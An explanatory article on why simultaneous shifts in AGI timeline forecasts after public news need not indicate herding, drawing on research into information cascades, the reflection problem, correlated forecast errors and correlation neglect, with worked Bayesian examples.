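# Why simultaneous forecast shifts after public news need not indicate herding

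## What is the difference between herding and reacting to the same news?

Economists use "herding" to mean moving towards what others are doing because they are doing it. Most research on herding concerns investors and professional forecasters, whose decisions and predictions tend to cluster. But people also cluster when they have all read the same news. The two can look identical to an observer, but they give quite different grounds for trusting the resulting agreement.

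Suppose a company demonstrates a new AI system on a Monday. The system finishes a long engineering project without help, and by evening everyone in the field has watched the recording. Twenty people publish forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, where AGI is roughly AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person can. By Friday all twenty have moved their dates earlier, and the median forecast has gone from 2036 to 2033. All twenty may have reached the same conclusion independently, or a few may have reached it and the rest followed them.

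### Three ways to get the same week

Each of the twenty may have watched the recording, judged it alone and decided that AGI was closer. In that case, each would have given the same date even without any contact with the others that week. The demonstration is then a common information shock, meaning news that many forecasters observe directly at about the same time, which gives each of them their own reason to revise.

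Alternatively, some forecasters may have learned from the others. A forecaster who knows little about engineering cannot tell whether the project was a hard one. On Wednesday she sees that three people she respects have moved their forecasts by four years, takes this as evidence that it was hard, and moves hers too. This is neither foolish nor dishonest. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) use the term social learning for updating one's beliefs by watching or talking to other people, which they say people do because others often have valuable information. Social learning can still lead to bad decisions. In one of their examples, patients refuse good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them.

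Some forecasters may instead have reported what was safe to report. A consultant might think the demonstration was a stunt and still privately expect AGI in 2040. But his colleagues have changed their forecasts, clients are asking, and he would rather be wrong along with everyone else than be the only one who missed it. So he publishes 2035, even though his belief hasn't changed. This is reputational herding, which means reporting a figure closer to other people's than one's true belief in order to look competent or avoid standing out.

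### Some terms

A forecast is what a person reports about a future event, which may differ from what they believe, as the consultant shows. A revision is a person's new forecast minus their previous forecast of the same event, so a move from 2036 to 2033 is a revision of minus three years. The consensus is the mean or median of a group's forecasts. To check for copying, researchers usually look at the lagged consensus, the one published before the forecaster reports, because a forecaster can only copy a number that already exists. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If AGI arrives in 2038, a forecast of 2033 has an error of five years, but nobody can calculate that error until AGI arrives.

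A public signal is evidence everyone sees, such as the recording. A private signal is evidence only one forecaster has, such as what they learned from a month of trying out the system under a confidentiality agreement.

Herding and reacting to the same news are not always easy to separate. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, point out that all the relevant information can be public while each person's opinion of its quality stays private. Their examples are whether a government has doctored the figures it just released and whether it is really committed to reform. Similarly, all twenty forecasters saw the recording of the demonstration, but each has a different hunch about whether the company showed the one project in fifty that worked. Those hunches come from different experience of company demonstrations. So people who have seen the same evidence can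 still learn from one another, and the shared recording does not rule out that some of the forecasters did.

### Intentional and spurious herding

Bikhchandani and Sharma's test for what they call intentional herding compares an investor's decision with the one she would have made without knowing what others had decided. She herds if she would have invested but drops the investment on finding that others decided against it, or if she would have stayed out but invests because others have. In both cases, she must be aware of what others did and be influenced by it.

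Herding differs from "spurious herding", in which people who face similar problems with similar information make similar decisions. For example, when interest rates suddenly rise, stocks become less attractive and many investors sell. This looks like herding, but the investors are reacting to public news about interest rates and need not have looked at what anyone else was doing.

In their other example, capital controls stop a country's residents from investing abroad, while foreigners can invest both in that country and at home. When foreign interest rates fall, foreigners buy the country's stocks and bonds from the residents. Each investor may only be choosing among the options open to her, but an observer sees one herd buying and another selling. Something similar could happen with forecasters who use different methods. Those who extrapolate trends in AI test scores might all move on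 Monday's news, while those who reason from the slow spread of past technologies barely move. This would look like herding within two camps, even if the forecasters in each camp had no contact with one another.

The labels "intentional" and "spurious" can mislead. Intentional herding includes forecasters with no motive to conform, such as the one who learned from three colleagues on Wednesday and was only trying to be right. In spurious herding, the forecasts really do move together, and only the appearance of copying is false.

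Economists also define herding in different ways, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues warn in a footnote. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in the New York Fed's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015), use the word only for a trader who disregards her private information to follow the crowd. Their definition excludes a forecaster who weighs her colleagues' dates alongside her own reading of the evidence, but Bikhchandani and Sharma's includes her if those dates changed what she did. The wider definition suits forecasts better because a forecaster can shift her date by six months in response to others without discarding her own evidence, whereas a trader either buys or sells. Applied to forecasts, herding means moving towards other people's forecasts because of those forecasts, and not because of the news.

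### Why watching them move does not settle it

Bikhchandani and Sharma write that telling the two kinds apart in data is "easier said than done and may even be impossible", because many things can affect an investment decision at once. The same is true of a forecast. To apply their test to the twenty forecasters, one would have to know what each would have published after seeing the demonstration but none of the others' new dates, and nobody observes that. Cipriani and Guarino criticize earlier empirical studies for ignoring this problem and treating clustered trades as herding, although public announcements also produce clusters.

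The econometrician Charles Manski called the general difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). He explained the name in a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), using the example of an observer who sees a person and the person's mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image may cause the person to move, the person may cause the image to move, or both may respond to a common external stimulus. The observer can't tell which by watching, however long, without knowing something about optics and people.

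Manski's point would hold even with a larger sample. If another eighty forecasters had also moved their dates that week, we could not tell herding from a shared reaction to the news any better than we could with twenty. A different kind of evidence would help, such as who had seen whose forecast before revising, or what forecasters had written down before seeing anyone else's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts a scene from the philosopher John Searle. People are scattered about a park when it starts to rain, and each of them runs to the one shelter in the middle. Dancers performing a piece in that park could make exactly the same movements. Searle wanted to separate acting together from merely acting at the same time, but his scene can be adapted to separate herding from reacting to the same news. Suppose a man under a thick tree has not felt a drop and runs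 because everyone else is running. He is herding, while the others are reacting to the rain, but someone watching from a balcony would see no difference between his run and theirs.

Forecasters have more opportunity to copy each other than investors do. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that investors herd much on individual stocks, because investors seldom see each other's holdings soon enough to act on them. People who publish AGI dates can read each other's forecasts within minutes, but this falls far short of showing that they copied them.

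### Mixed causes

All three explanations can apply in the same week. Five of the twenty forecasters might have judged the recording alone, ten learned from those five, and the last five played it safe. More than one explanation can even apply to the same person. A forecaster might move her estimate by two years because of the recording, then by one more after seeing her colleagues' forecasts, and publish a single number that combines both changes.

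The causes also occur in sequence, since the dates that people copied on Thursday were responses to Monday's demonstration. The demonstration may therefore have led to all twenty revisions, although only five people evaluated it. In that case, it is fair to say both that the forecasters were reacting to the news and that they were copying each other.

Forecasters could make it easier to tell herding from a shared reaction to news by publishing their own reading of the evidence separately from what they took from others, and a few do something like this. One commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives probabilities for the automation of AI research and then adds that deference to other experts does not push them much later. The post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks more forecasters to do this. Its author suspected that people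 were treating each other's dates as independent impressions when all the knowledge behind them came from the same ten or so people. The author had no count to support this, but a list of published dates would not have been enough to refute it.

### Independent and wrong

Even if none of the twenty copied each other, they could all be wrong in the same direction. The company might have spent months training its system on projects very like the one in the recording, without telling anyone. Any competent viewer would then have overrated what the system could do elsewhere, even watching alone. This misleading part of a public signal is called common noise. Asking more people does not remove it, because they have all seen the same recording.

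Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding efficient, meaning that people made good use of the information they had, even if that information was poor.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared a range of AI forecasts with 18 months of results. AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had all expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

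None of this shows whether the forecasters influenced one another. But Todd, whose forecasts were also mostly too slow, gives a reason for his misses that doesn't involve copying. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last or fade, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two outcomes. Anyone who looked at the same trend and hedged the same way would have made the same mistake, even without having heard of him.

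Forecasters can agree closely and be badly wrong without copying one another. *Experts' earning forecasts*, a study of analysts who predict company earnings, found that the analysts disagreed with one another far less than they disagreed with the eventual result, and treats this as a strong sign of herding. It considers whether competent people with the same information would naturally converge, but rejects this explanation, arguing that such large errors show the information was ambiguous. Ambiguous information would indeed leave room for disagreement, but large errors can also come from misleading information, which can lead analysts to similar wrong forecasts independently.

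Evidence that forecasters copied one another does not show that they were wrong, either. In *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game*, Curty and Marsili model forecasters who can either look for information or follow others. They note that following others can be a very efficient way to pool knowledge scattered among many people, but that it may fail dramatically once the majority relies on it.

### What a reader should do with the new date

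Someone planning around the new consensus of 2033 needs to know how much evidence supports it. If the twenty forecasters judged independently, the consensus reflects twenty assessments of one demonstration. That is good evidence that the demonstration impresses informed people but much weaker evidence that it was representative, so the planner would want to investigate the demonstration. If most of the forecasters learned from a few, the consensus reflects only a few assessments, and the planner would want to find out who moved early and what they knew. If many reported whatever forecast seemed safe, the published median may not match what the group believes, and an anonymous poll would be more informative than another round of signed forecasts.

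Bikhchandani and Sharma give an example of how misleading a count of investors can be. A hundred investors are considering an emerging market. Twenty think it is a good investment, eighty do not, and nobody knows what the others think. If they pooled their assessments, they would stay out. But they decide one after another, and the first few happen to be optimists. Some of the pessimists see them invest, revise their beliefs and follow. Others follow them in turn, until most of the hundred have invested. A count would then suggest broad support for a decision that eighty of them would have rejected on their own.

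The forecasters can misjudge the count as well. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* lists overconfidence, meaning that people hold on to their dates too firmly, as one of the harms of hidden deference. A forecaster who was among the first to move can see on Friday that nineteen colleagues agree with her and grow surer of her date, without knowing that a dozen of them took it from her.

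## Why do forecasters who never see each other move together?

Forecasters who have no contact will still move together if they start from similar beliefs and see the same evidence. How closely they move together depends on how reliable that evidence is compared with what else each of them knows. With a few assumptions, one can calculate how much agreement the news would produce without any copying.

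### Three forecasters in separate offices

Suppose three forecasters each watch Monday's recording alone and publish new dates without seeing the others'. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Before Monday, all three forecasters expected AGI in 2045, with a standard deviation of ten years. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between such a guess and the truth, and its square is the variance, here 100. On its own, the recording points to 2033. Recordings like it are typically off by five years, so its noise has a variance of 25. Each forecaster also has private evidence that is typically off by ten years, a variance of 100. This evidence points to 2039 for the first, 2045 for the second and 2051 for the third.

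Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells each forecaster how to combine these. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best forecast is a weighted average, in which each source counts in proportion to its precision. Precision is one divided by the variance. The old belief has a precision of 0.01, the recording 0.04 and the private evidence 0.01, which add up to 0.06. The weights are therefore 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6:

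new forecast = (1/6 × 2045) + (2/3 × 2033) + (1/6 × private date)

| Private evidence points to | New forecast | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 2036 | −9 years |
| 2045 | 2037 | −8 years |
| 2051 | 2038 | −7 years |

The third forecaster moved her date for AGI seven years earlier, even though her own evidence suggested that it was further off than she had thought. She never saw the other forecasts, and seven years was exactly how far she should have moved, but someone who knew about her evidence might suspect her of following the crowd.

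If the same week were run thousands of times, with a new arrival date for AGI, a new recording and new private evidence each time, a forecaster's revisions would have a variance of 83.3. About 80.6 of this would come from the true date, which all the evidence tracks, and the noise in the recording, both of which affect every forecaster alike. The other 2.8 would come from the noise in her private evidence. The correlation between two forecasters' revisions is the shared part divided by the whole, which is 0.97, where 1 would mean that they moved in lockstep.

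Their errors are also correlated, at 0.83, because 13.9 of the 16.7 variance in each forecaster's error comes from the belief they all started with and the noise in the recording they all watched.

Without the recording, the revisions would still correlate at 0.5, because everyone's private evidence tracks the same true date. So even forecasters who share no news will tend to move in the same direction if their evidence is informative.

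### News brings forecasts closer together

The three forecasters above started from the same date. Suppose instead that one forecaster expects AGI in 2060 and another in 2040, each give or take ten years, and that both watch the recording but have no private evidence. Each now gives her old belief a weight of 1/5 and the recording 4/5, so the first forecaster moves to 2038.4 and the second to 2034.4. The gap between them shrinks from 20 years to 4. The first moves more than 21 years and the second less than 6, because the first, who seems to an observer to be conforming, started further from what the recording showed.

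This depends on both of them trusting the recording equally. Suppose two forecasters agree on 2045, but one thinks the recording is typically off by five years, while the other suspects a stunt and allows for thirty. After watching it, the first says 2035.4 and the second 2043.8, so the same news has moved them more than eight years apart. Something similar may happen with real forecasters. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists that began in 1968. They found that disagreement about economic growth rose during recessions, most of all in the Great Recession and the pandemic, although every forecaster knew about both.

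### Small spread, large error

In the example with a shared starting point, forecasts typically differ from their average by 1.7 years, because the forecasters differ only in their private evidence, which is off by ten years and gets a weight of one sixth. Each forecast is typically wrong by 4.1 years, so the forecasts are much closer to one another than to the truth, even though the forecasters have never been in contact.

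In their 2004 paper *Experts' earning forecasts*, Olivier Guedj and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud took this same pattern as evidence of copying. They studied company-earnings forecasts from 1987 to 2004 for American, European, British and Japanese stocks, with an average of about eleven analysts following each American company. They divided the typical error by the typical spread and called the result the herding ratio. It was about 7 for companies in the eurozone, 10 for those in the S&P 500 index, 20 for Britain and Japan, and 40 for all the American companies together. Elsewhere they put the error at 3 to 10 times the spread, which is hard to reconcile with the higher ratios, but all of these figures put the error well above the spread. They also found that analysts' forecasts drew closer together as the earnings announcement approached, and took this as a second sign of herding.

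They rejected shared information as an explanation. They argued that if the information was ambiguous enough to cause such large errors, rational analysts' forecasts would differ from each other by about as much as they missed the actual outcome. They concluded that a spread far smaller than the error "can only be explained by a copy-cat mechanism".

The three forecasters in separate offices are a counterexample. Their error is about 2.4 times their spread, although all of them are rational and none of them copied. More generally, if h is the precision of everything the forecasters share (0.05 in the example) and s the precision of each one's private evidence (0.01), then

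error ÷ spread = √(1 + h/s)

Spread and error are equal only when h is zero, meaning that the forecasters share no useful information, which can hardly be true of analysts who read the same company's accounts. Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, also expect spread and error to be about equal, but for forecasters who are independent and "fully heterogeneous with respect to information", a condition that rules out shared news. They simulated forecasters who could either use their own information or pool guesses with their peers, and obtained ratios close to those in the earnings data. The simulation contained no public news, so it shows that herding can produce a wide gap between spread and error but doesn't rule out other causes.

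The formula also shows roughly how much shared information could explain. A ratio of 3 requires the shared information to be 8 times as precise as the private evidence, which seems quite possible. A ratio of 10 requires it to be 99 times as precise, and a ratio of 40 about 1,600 times, both of which are much harder to believe.

But events that happen after everyone has forecast also cause shared error. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, show that the uncertainty of a forecast equals the disagreement among forecasters plus the expected variability of future shocks that affect them all. Suppose that events such as wars and chip shortages typically shift the arrival of AGI ten years earlier or later. The typical error in the example then rises from 4.1 years to 10.8, the spread stays at 1.7, and the ratio rises from 2.4 to about 6.5.

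Shocks that come after a forecast can explain large errors a year ahead better than large errors at the last minute. According to *Experts' earning forecasts*, analysts were still off by 100% to 200% of the predicted earnings just before the announcement, when there was little time for anything new to happen. Even then, a company may know of losses it hasn't disclosed to any analyst. Guedj and Bouchaud suggest that analysts are too optimistic on average because companies release overly positive information. That would mislead every analyst at once, although the measured average optimism is too small to account for much of the error.

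So herding may well have contributed to the ratios in the earnings data, especially the highest ones, but it was a mistake to rule out other causes.

### Measuring how much forecasters share

Since spread reflects only what forecasters do not share, and error reflects everything, comparing the two should reveal how much information they have in common. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, turned this into a formula. Their model is close to the one above, with one common signal and one private signal for each analyst. They call their measure "consensus", but it is not an average forecast. It is the part of the forecasters' uncertainty that they all have in common, as a fraction of the total:

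ρ = (SE − D/N) ÷ (D × (1 − 1/N) + SE)

D is the expected variance of the forecasts around their average, SE is the expected squared error of that average, and N is the number of forecasters. If everyone's private evidence is equally good, ρ equals h/(h + s). For twenty forecasters like the three above, D is 2.8 and SE is 14.0, so ρ is 0.83, the same as the correlation between their errors.

Barron and colleagues report two early uses of their approach. One study found that when companies began publishing quarterly results for each line of business, ρ rose immediately among their analysts and stayed higher, as the model predicts when people receive more news in common. The other estimated that private information accounted for 20% of the precision of analysts' information a year before an annual earnings announcement and 56% just before it. Under the formula from the last section, those shares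 imply errors of only about 2.2 times the spread a year ahead and 1.3 times just before the announcement. These ratios are far below those in *Experts' earning forecasts*, so the size of the gap between errors and spread is in some doubt.

A more basic limitation for detecting herding is that Barron and colleagues assume analysts report their honest best estimates from their own information. They note that public and private information become harder to distinguish if some analysts use other analysts' forecasts as a source, and they call the effect of herding on their measure "an open issue".

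The problem appears if we change the example so that only one person, Anna, sees the recording. She has no private evidence, so she moves from 2045 to 2035.4 and publishes that date. The three forecasters know that she started from 2045 and how reliable her source is, so they can work out that the recording pointed to 2033. They give that date a weight of two thirds, add their own private evidence, and publish 2036, 2037 and 2038.

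They published the same dates when they had all watched the recording themselves, and the spread, the errors and ρ are also the same. Nobody influenced anybody in that case, but in this one all three moved because of Anna's forecast.

### The reflection problem

Anna's case is an example of the reflection problem, which Manski compared to watching a person and their mirror image move together. In his terms, herding is an endogenous effect, meaning that a person's behavior depends on how common that behavior is in her group. A shared response to news is a correlated effect, in which members of a group behave alike because they are similar or face the same circumstances.

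A simple version of his model shows why group behavior alone cannot separate them. Suppose each forecaster's revision is the sum of her own response to the news and some fraction b of the group's average revision. If everyone's own response is eight years and b is zero, the group moves by eight years. If everyone's own response is only four years and b is one half, each forecaster moves four years because of the news and another four (half of eight) because of the group, so the group again moves by eight years. An own response of two years with b at three quarters also gives eight.

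An observer who sees only the eight years can explain them with any value of b that is at least zero and less than one, by choosing a suitable value for the news. Watching a hundred more groups doesn't help if everyone within each group gets the same news, because each group can be explained in the same two ways.

Manski showed that researchers can estimate b from the data only under fairly special conditions. The news must differ between people in the same group, so that some of them have only the group to react to. It must also differ on average between groups, because otherwise every group will move by the same amount and researchers can't see how a bigger group movement affects its members. And researchers must already know who belongs to which group, because they can't infer from the behavior alone whom people are following. None of these conditions is met when everyone in the field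 watches a demonstration on the same day and can then read each other's posts for a week.

In the 1991 version of his paper, Manski used this to explain a long-running disagreement between disciplines. Many economists regarded social influence as an illusion created by individual choices, while sociologists and social psychologists typically regarded it as fundamental. He thought neither side had been forced to give way because the available data on behavior fit both views. The two other kinds of evidence he listed were experiments that assign people to groups at random and people's own statements about why they acted as they did.

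### How many forecasts are twenty forecasts?

If two people's errors are strongly correlated, the second person's forecast adds little to the first, whatever the reason for the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones.

That smaller number is easy to work out when all the forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. If a single forecast has an error variance of v, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With independent errors it would be v/n. The number of independent forecasts that would do as well as the n correlated ones is therefore

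n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 20 and r = 0.83, the effective number of forecasters is about 1.2. Averaging all twenty forecasts reduces the typical error from 4.1 years to 3.7, a gain of about four months. Adding more forecasters can never raise the effective number above 1/r, which is also about 1.2 here. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call Clemen and Winkler's result surprising in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, because an additional correlated expert usually contributes so little.

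Real forecasters can be just as correlated. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Diebold and colleagues estimated correlations between errors of 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for forecasts of inflation. By the formula, the 38 participants in an average survey, forecasting one quarter ahead, were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters for growth and 1.7 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts reduced the mean squared error by 16%, and averaging fifteen by only 18.5%. Diebold and colleagues point to the large overlap in what economists know, and their data also show that recessions tended to catch the forecasters by surprise. The correlation for growth is about the same as among the forecasters in separate offices, so by itself it gives no reason to think that the economists copied one another, though it doesn't rule that out.

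AI models can also make correlated mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine models from seven families the same prompt, asking how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together, the nine models were worth only about two independent votes, so choosing models from different developers was not enough to make their mistakes independent.

The effective number describes the plain average of the forecasts, not everything the forecasters know. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast*, show that an average gives too much weight to common information and too little to private information. In the example, each forecaster rightly gives the recording four times the weight of her own evidence, but averaging the twenty forecasts counts the same recording twenty times. The twenty pieces of private evidence are together five times as precise as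 the recording. If they point to 2045 on average, the average forecast will be 2037, while someone who could see all the private evidence would forecast 2043. That person's typical error would be 2 years instead of 3.7.

The formula is also a poor guide to how well a majority vote would do. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who all copy a single vote some of the time and otherwise decide independently. Their votes are correlated, so the effective number has a ceiling, but a larger group still helps when nobody copies.

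### Do people discount shared sources?

Someone who treats the twenty forecasts as independent will expect their average to be off by about eleven months, but it will be off by 3.7 years. This mistake is called correlation neglect. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe it as a type of double-counting, in which people treat what they hear from others as independent although it comes partly from the same source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to people who consult an AI system that has seen some of the same evidence they have and then take its agreement as independent support.

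The clearest experiment is in Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and were paid for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was the average, 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw the first computer's 12, followed by the average of 12 with each of the other three, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They knew how the computers had produced these numbers and had to pass a test on it before starting. To find the best answer, they only had to undo the averages and recover the original 9, 10 and 0. Anyone who averaged the four numbers on the screen instead would get 9.88, because the 12 would count several times.

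The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly, and in the direction of double-counting, in nine of the ten tasks. Double-counting cost the second group about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned beyond their show-up fee. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, people spent longer on the tasks but did no better.

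They also scored each participant from 0, for fully allowing for the shared source, to 1, for ignoring it completely. The median was 0.68 with the correlated messages and 0.05 with the independent ones. But most participants were close to 0 or 1, and those with better school grades and reasoning scores tended to do better.

Most of the participants who went wrong could do the arithmetic. When there were only two computers and one average to undo, the median score fell to zero. When participants with the full set of computers worked with both the correlated and the independent messages, which drew their attention to the difference, the great majority answered correctly. The difficulty seems to be noticing the shared source among many messages. Readers of AGI forecasts will probably find this harder, because they see far more than four messages and have no diagram showing who relied on whom.

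Not knowing who relied on whom can also lead to the opposite mistake. In *Did You See What I Saw?*, Kwasnica, Velthuis and Williams (2019) had people forecast the earnings of an imaginary company. Each participant chose one of two sources of information, made a forecast, saw another randomly chosen participant's forecast, and then revised their own without knowing whether the other person had used the same source. On the whole, participants gave the other forecast too little weight, largely because they underestimated how much it revealed about what the other person had seen. Less sophisticated participants gave the other person's information too much weight when they learned only that it was good news about the company, not a figure.

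The mistake people make may depend on how strongly their sources are correlated. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals and too little to weakly correlated ones. What people want to hear also matters. Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants two reports on how they had done in an IQ test and asked whether both came from the same source. People generally underestimated how likely two identical reports were to share a source, and they did so more when the reports were flattering. This difference disappeared when the reports did not reflect on the participants.

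## When do forecasters copy one another, and why?

Forecasters may follow one another to learn from each other's forecasts or because agreeing is safer. In the theory of information cascades, the desire to learn can by itself lead people who only want to be right to ignore their own evidence and follow the few who happened to speak first.

### How a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch worked out the theory in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), independently of the economist Abhijit Banerjee, who published *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* the same year. In the simplest case in *A Theory of Fads*, people choose between two options in turn, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why.

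Suppose a newspaper asks forecasters, one at a time, whether AGI will arrive before 2035, and prints each yes or no before asking the next person. Both answers are equally likely at the start. Each forecaster has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

Ruth answers first. She has only her own evidence, which favors yes, so she says yes. Tom can tell from her answer what her evidence was. If his own evidence also favors yes, he says yes. If it favors no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he flips a coin.

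Nadia comes third and sees two yeses. Ruth's yes must reflect her evidence, and Tom's probably reflects his, although he may have flipped a coin. By Bayes' rule, this makes yes 75% likely before Nadia considers her own evidence. If her evidence points to no, the probability falls to 57%, which is still more than half, so she says yes. Her answer is the same whichever way her evidence points, and the fourth forecaster therefore learns nothing from it. He is in the same position as Nadia and says yes too, as does every forecaster after him.

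If Tom had said no, his answer would have cancelled Ruth's, and Nadia would have been in the same position Ruth was. A cascade therefore starts once one answer leads the other by two. This happens after the first two answers 79% of the time, and the chance that no cascade has started after ten answers is about 1 in 2,500.

When private evidence is right with probability p, the probability that a cascade settles on the right answer is

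p(p + 1) ÷ (2(1 − p + p²))

For p = 0.7, the probability that a cascade is correct is 0.753, so about 25% of cascades are wrong. A forecaster who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so seeing hundreds of answers barely helps. If the newspaper had printed each person's evidence instead of their answer, the thousandth forecaster would almost certainly have been right.

Some of these mistakes happen because forecasters who are torn flip a coin. If they all followed their own evidence instead, only about 16% of cascades would be wrong. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a second forecaster who slightly overrates her own evidence would follow it when torn, and that everyone after her would benefit on average.

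If Ruth answers first and everyone knows she is slightly better informed than the others, with evidence that is right 71% of the time, Tom repeats her answer even when his own evidence disagrees, and so does everyone after him. The whole group then depends on one person's evidence and is wrong 29% of the time. The Talmud describes a voting order that guards against this, in which judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior.

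The same thing happens if the newspaper first publishes a report that is right 71% of the time. All the forecasters, including Ruth, give the report's answer regardless of their own evidence. The printed list of answers looks just like a cascade, even though no forecaster has copied another.

### Why dates are harder to copy blindly

A cascade like Nadia's can happen only when people answer one after another. If the newspaper had collected every answer before printing any, she would have had nobody to follow.

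They also depend on coarse answers, such as yes or no. Readers could not tell whether Nadia's yes meant that she was 57% sure or far surer. Suppose the newspaper prints probabilities instead. Ruth says 70%. Tom says 84% if his evidence agrees with hers and 50% if it doesn't. If Tom says 84%, Nadia says 93% if her evidence agrees with theirs and 70% if it doesn't. Readers can now infer each forecaster's evidence from the printed probabilities, so the evidence keeps accumulating and later forecasters converge on the truth.

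Adding a few more options may not help. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' later examples, people choose between 0, ½ and 1, and the penalty grows with the square of the error. Someone who is 70% sure does best by choosing ½. So Ruth chooses ½ whatever her evidence, nobody learns anything from her choice, and everyone else chooses ½ too.

A published AGI date is more like a probability than a yes-or-no answer. A forecaster with strong private evidence can shift her date by three years and one with weak evidence by six months, and others can see the difference. A pure cascade is therefore an unlikely explanation when twenty forecasters publish twenty slightly different dates.

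Banerjee's own model is an exception, in which people copy exact numbers even though they could choose any number. He assumed that only an exactly right answer is rewarded and that some people have no evidence. A number someone else has named may be exactly right, but a number close to it almost certainly isn't, so it makes sense to repeat the first number. A prize for naming the exact year of AGI could have this effect. But most forecasters gain something from being close, so they have less reason to ignore their own evidence entirely.

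A forecaster's date can also reveal less about her evidence than the theory assumes. In the earlier example, three people could work out what Anna had seen in the recording only because they knew her old date and how reliable her source was. Readers seldom know these things about a real forecaster. If she moves her date by two years, she may have weak new evidence, or strong evidence that she doesn't quite trust.

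Romano (2009), in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, distinguishes a cascade, in which people act the same way whatever their private evidence, from a herd, in which they all act the same way but some would have acted differently on different evidence. If private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, someone will eventually have strong enough evidence to break away, and public belief will converge on the truth. But people may learn from one another so slowly that, in practice, the result is much the same as a cascade.

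### Small news, large shifts

A cascade of a thousand yeses rests on the evidence of about two people, so a small amount of new evidence can break it. Suppose a public report, as reliable as one forecaster's evidence, now says that AGI will not arrive before 2035. The probability of yes falls from 75% to 57%. If the next forecaster's own evidence also points to no, the probability falls to 36%, and she says no. By the same arithmetic, even a report that was right only 57% of the time would make her use her own evidence again.

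Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much an occasional public report would help a line of 1,000 people whose evidence was right 75% of the time. With no reports, the line ended in the correct cascade 81% of the time. That figure rose to 86% with an average of one report and to 98% with an average of ten.

News that the truth may have changed can be enough to make a crowd of forecasters reverse its answer, even if the truth has not changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the truth is redrawn at random after the hundredth answer, and so a 5% chance that it is different. The next forecaster can no longer rely on the old answers, so she uses her own evidence, and the crowd ends up reversing its answer a little over 9% of the time.

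Cascades can make a joint shift after a demonstration hard to interpret. Suppose many forecasters had private evidence that AGI was close, but had said for years that it was far off, mainly because a few prominent people said so first. A modest demonstration might then cause a large shift, as each person started using the evidence they had held back. The shift would be large because they had copied each other earlier, even though nobody copied anybody that week. A shift that seems out of proportion to the news is therefore not good evidence that people are copying each other now.

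Examples of broken cascades are hard to confirm for much the same reason. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues cited a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers, where use of a new hybrid seed rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. This may have been a cascade that broke, but the villagers gave up the seed because they decided the corn tasted worse, and each household could have found that out on its own by eating it.

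### Do people follow in the laboratory?

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what evidence everyone has. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt used this advantage in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and a second urn held one "a" and two "b" balls. They picked an urn at random and privately showed each of six participants one ball from it, replacing it each time, so a single ball pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time. Each participant then announced in turn which urn they thought it was and earned $2 if they were right.

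In 56 rounds, the early guesses gave later participants good reason to ignore their own ball. Cascades formed in 41 of these rounds, including some in which every participant chose the wrong urn.

In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming. Substantial cascades also formed in that version. Bikhchandani and colleagues' review also describes experiments in which some professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices against their own evidence.

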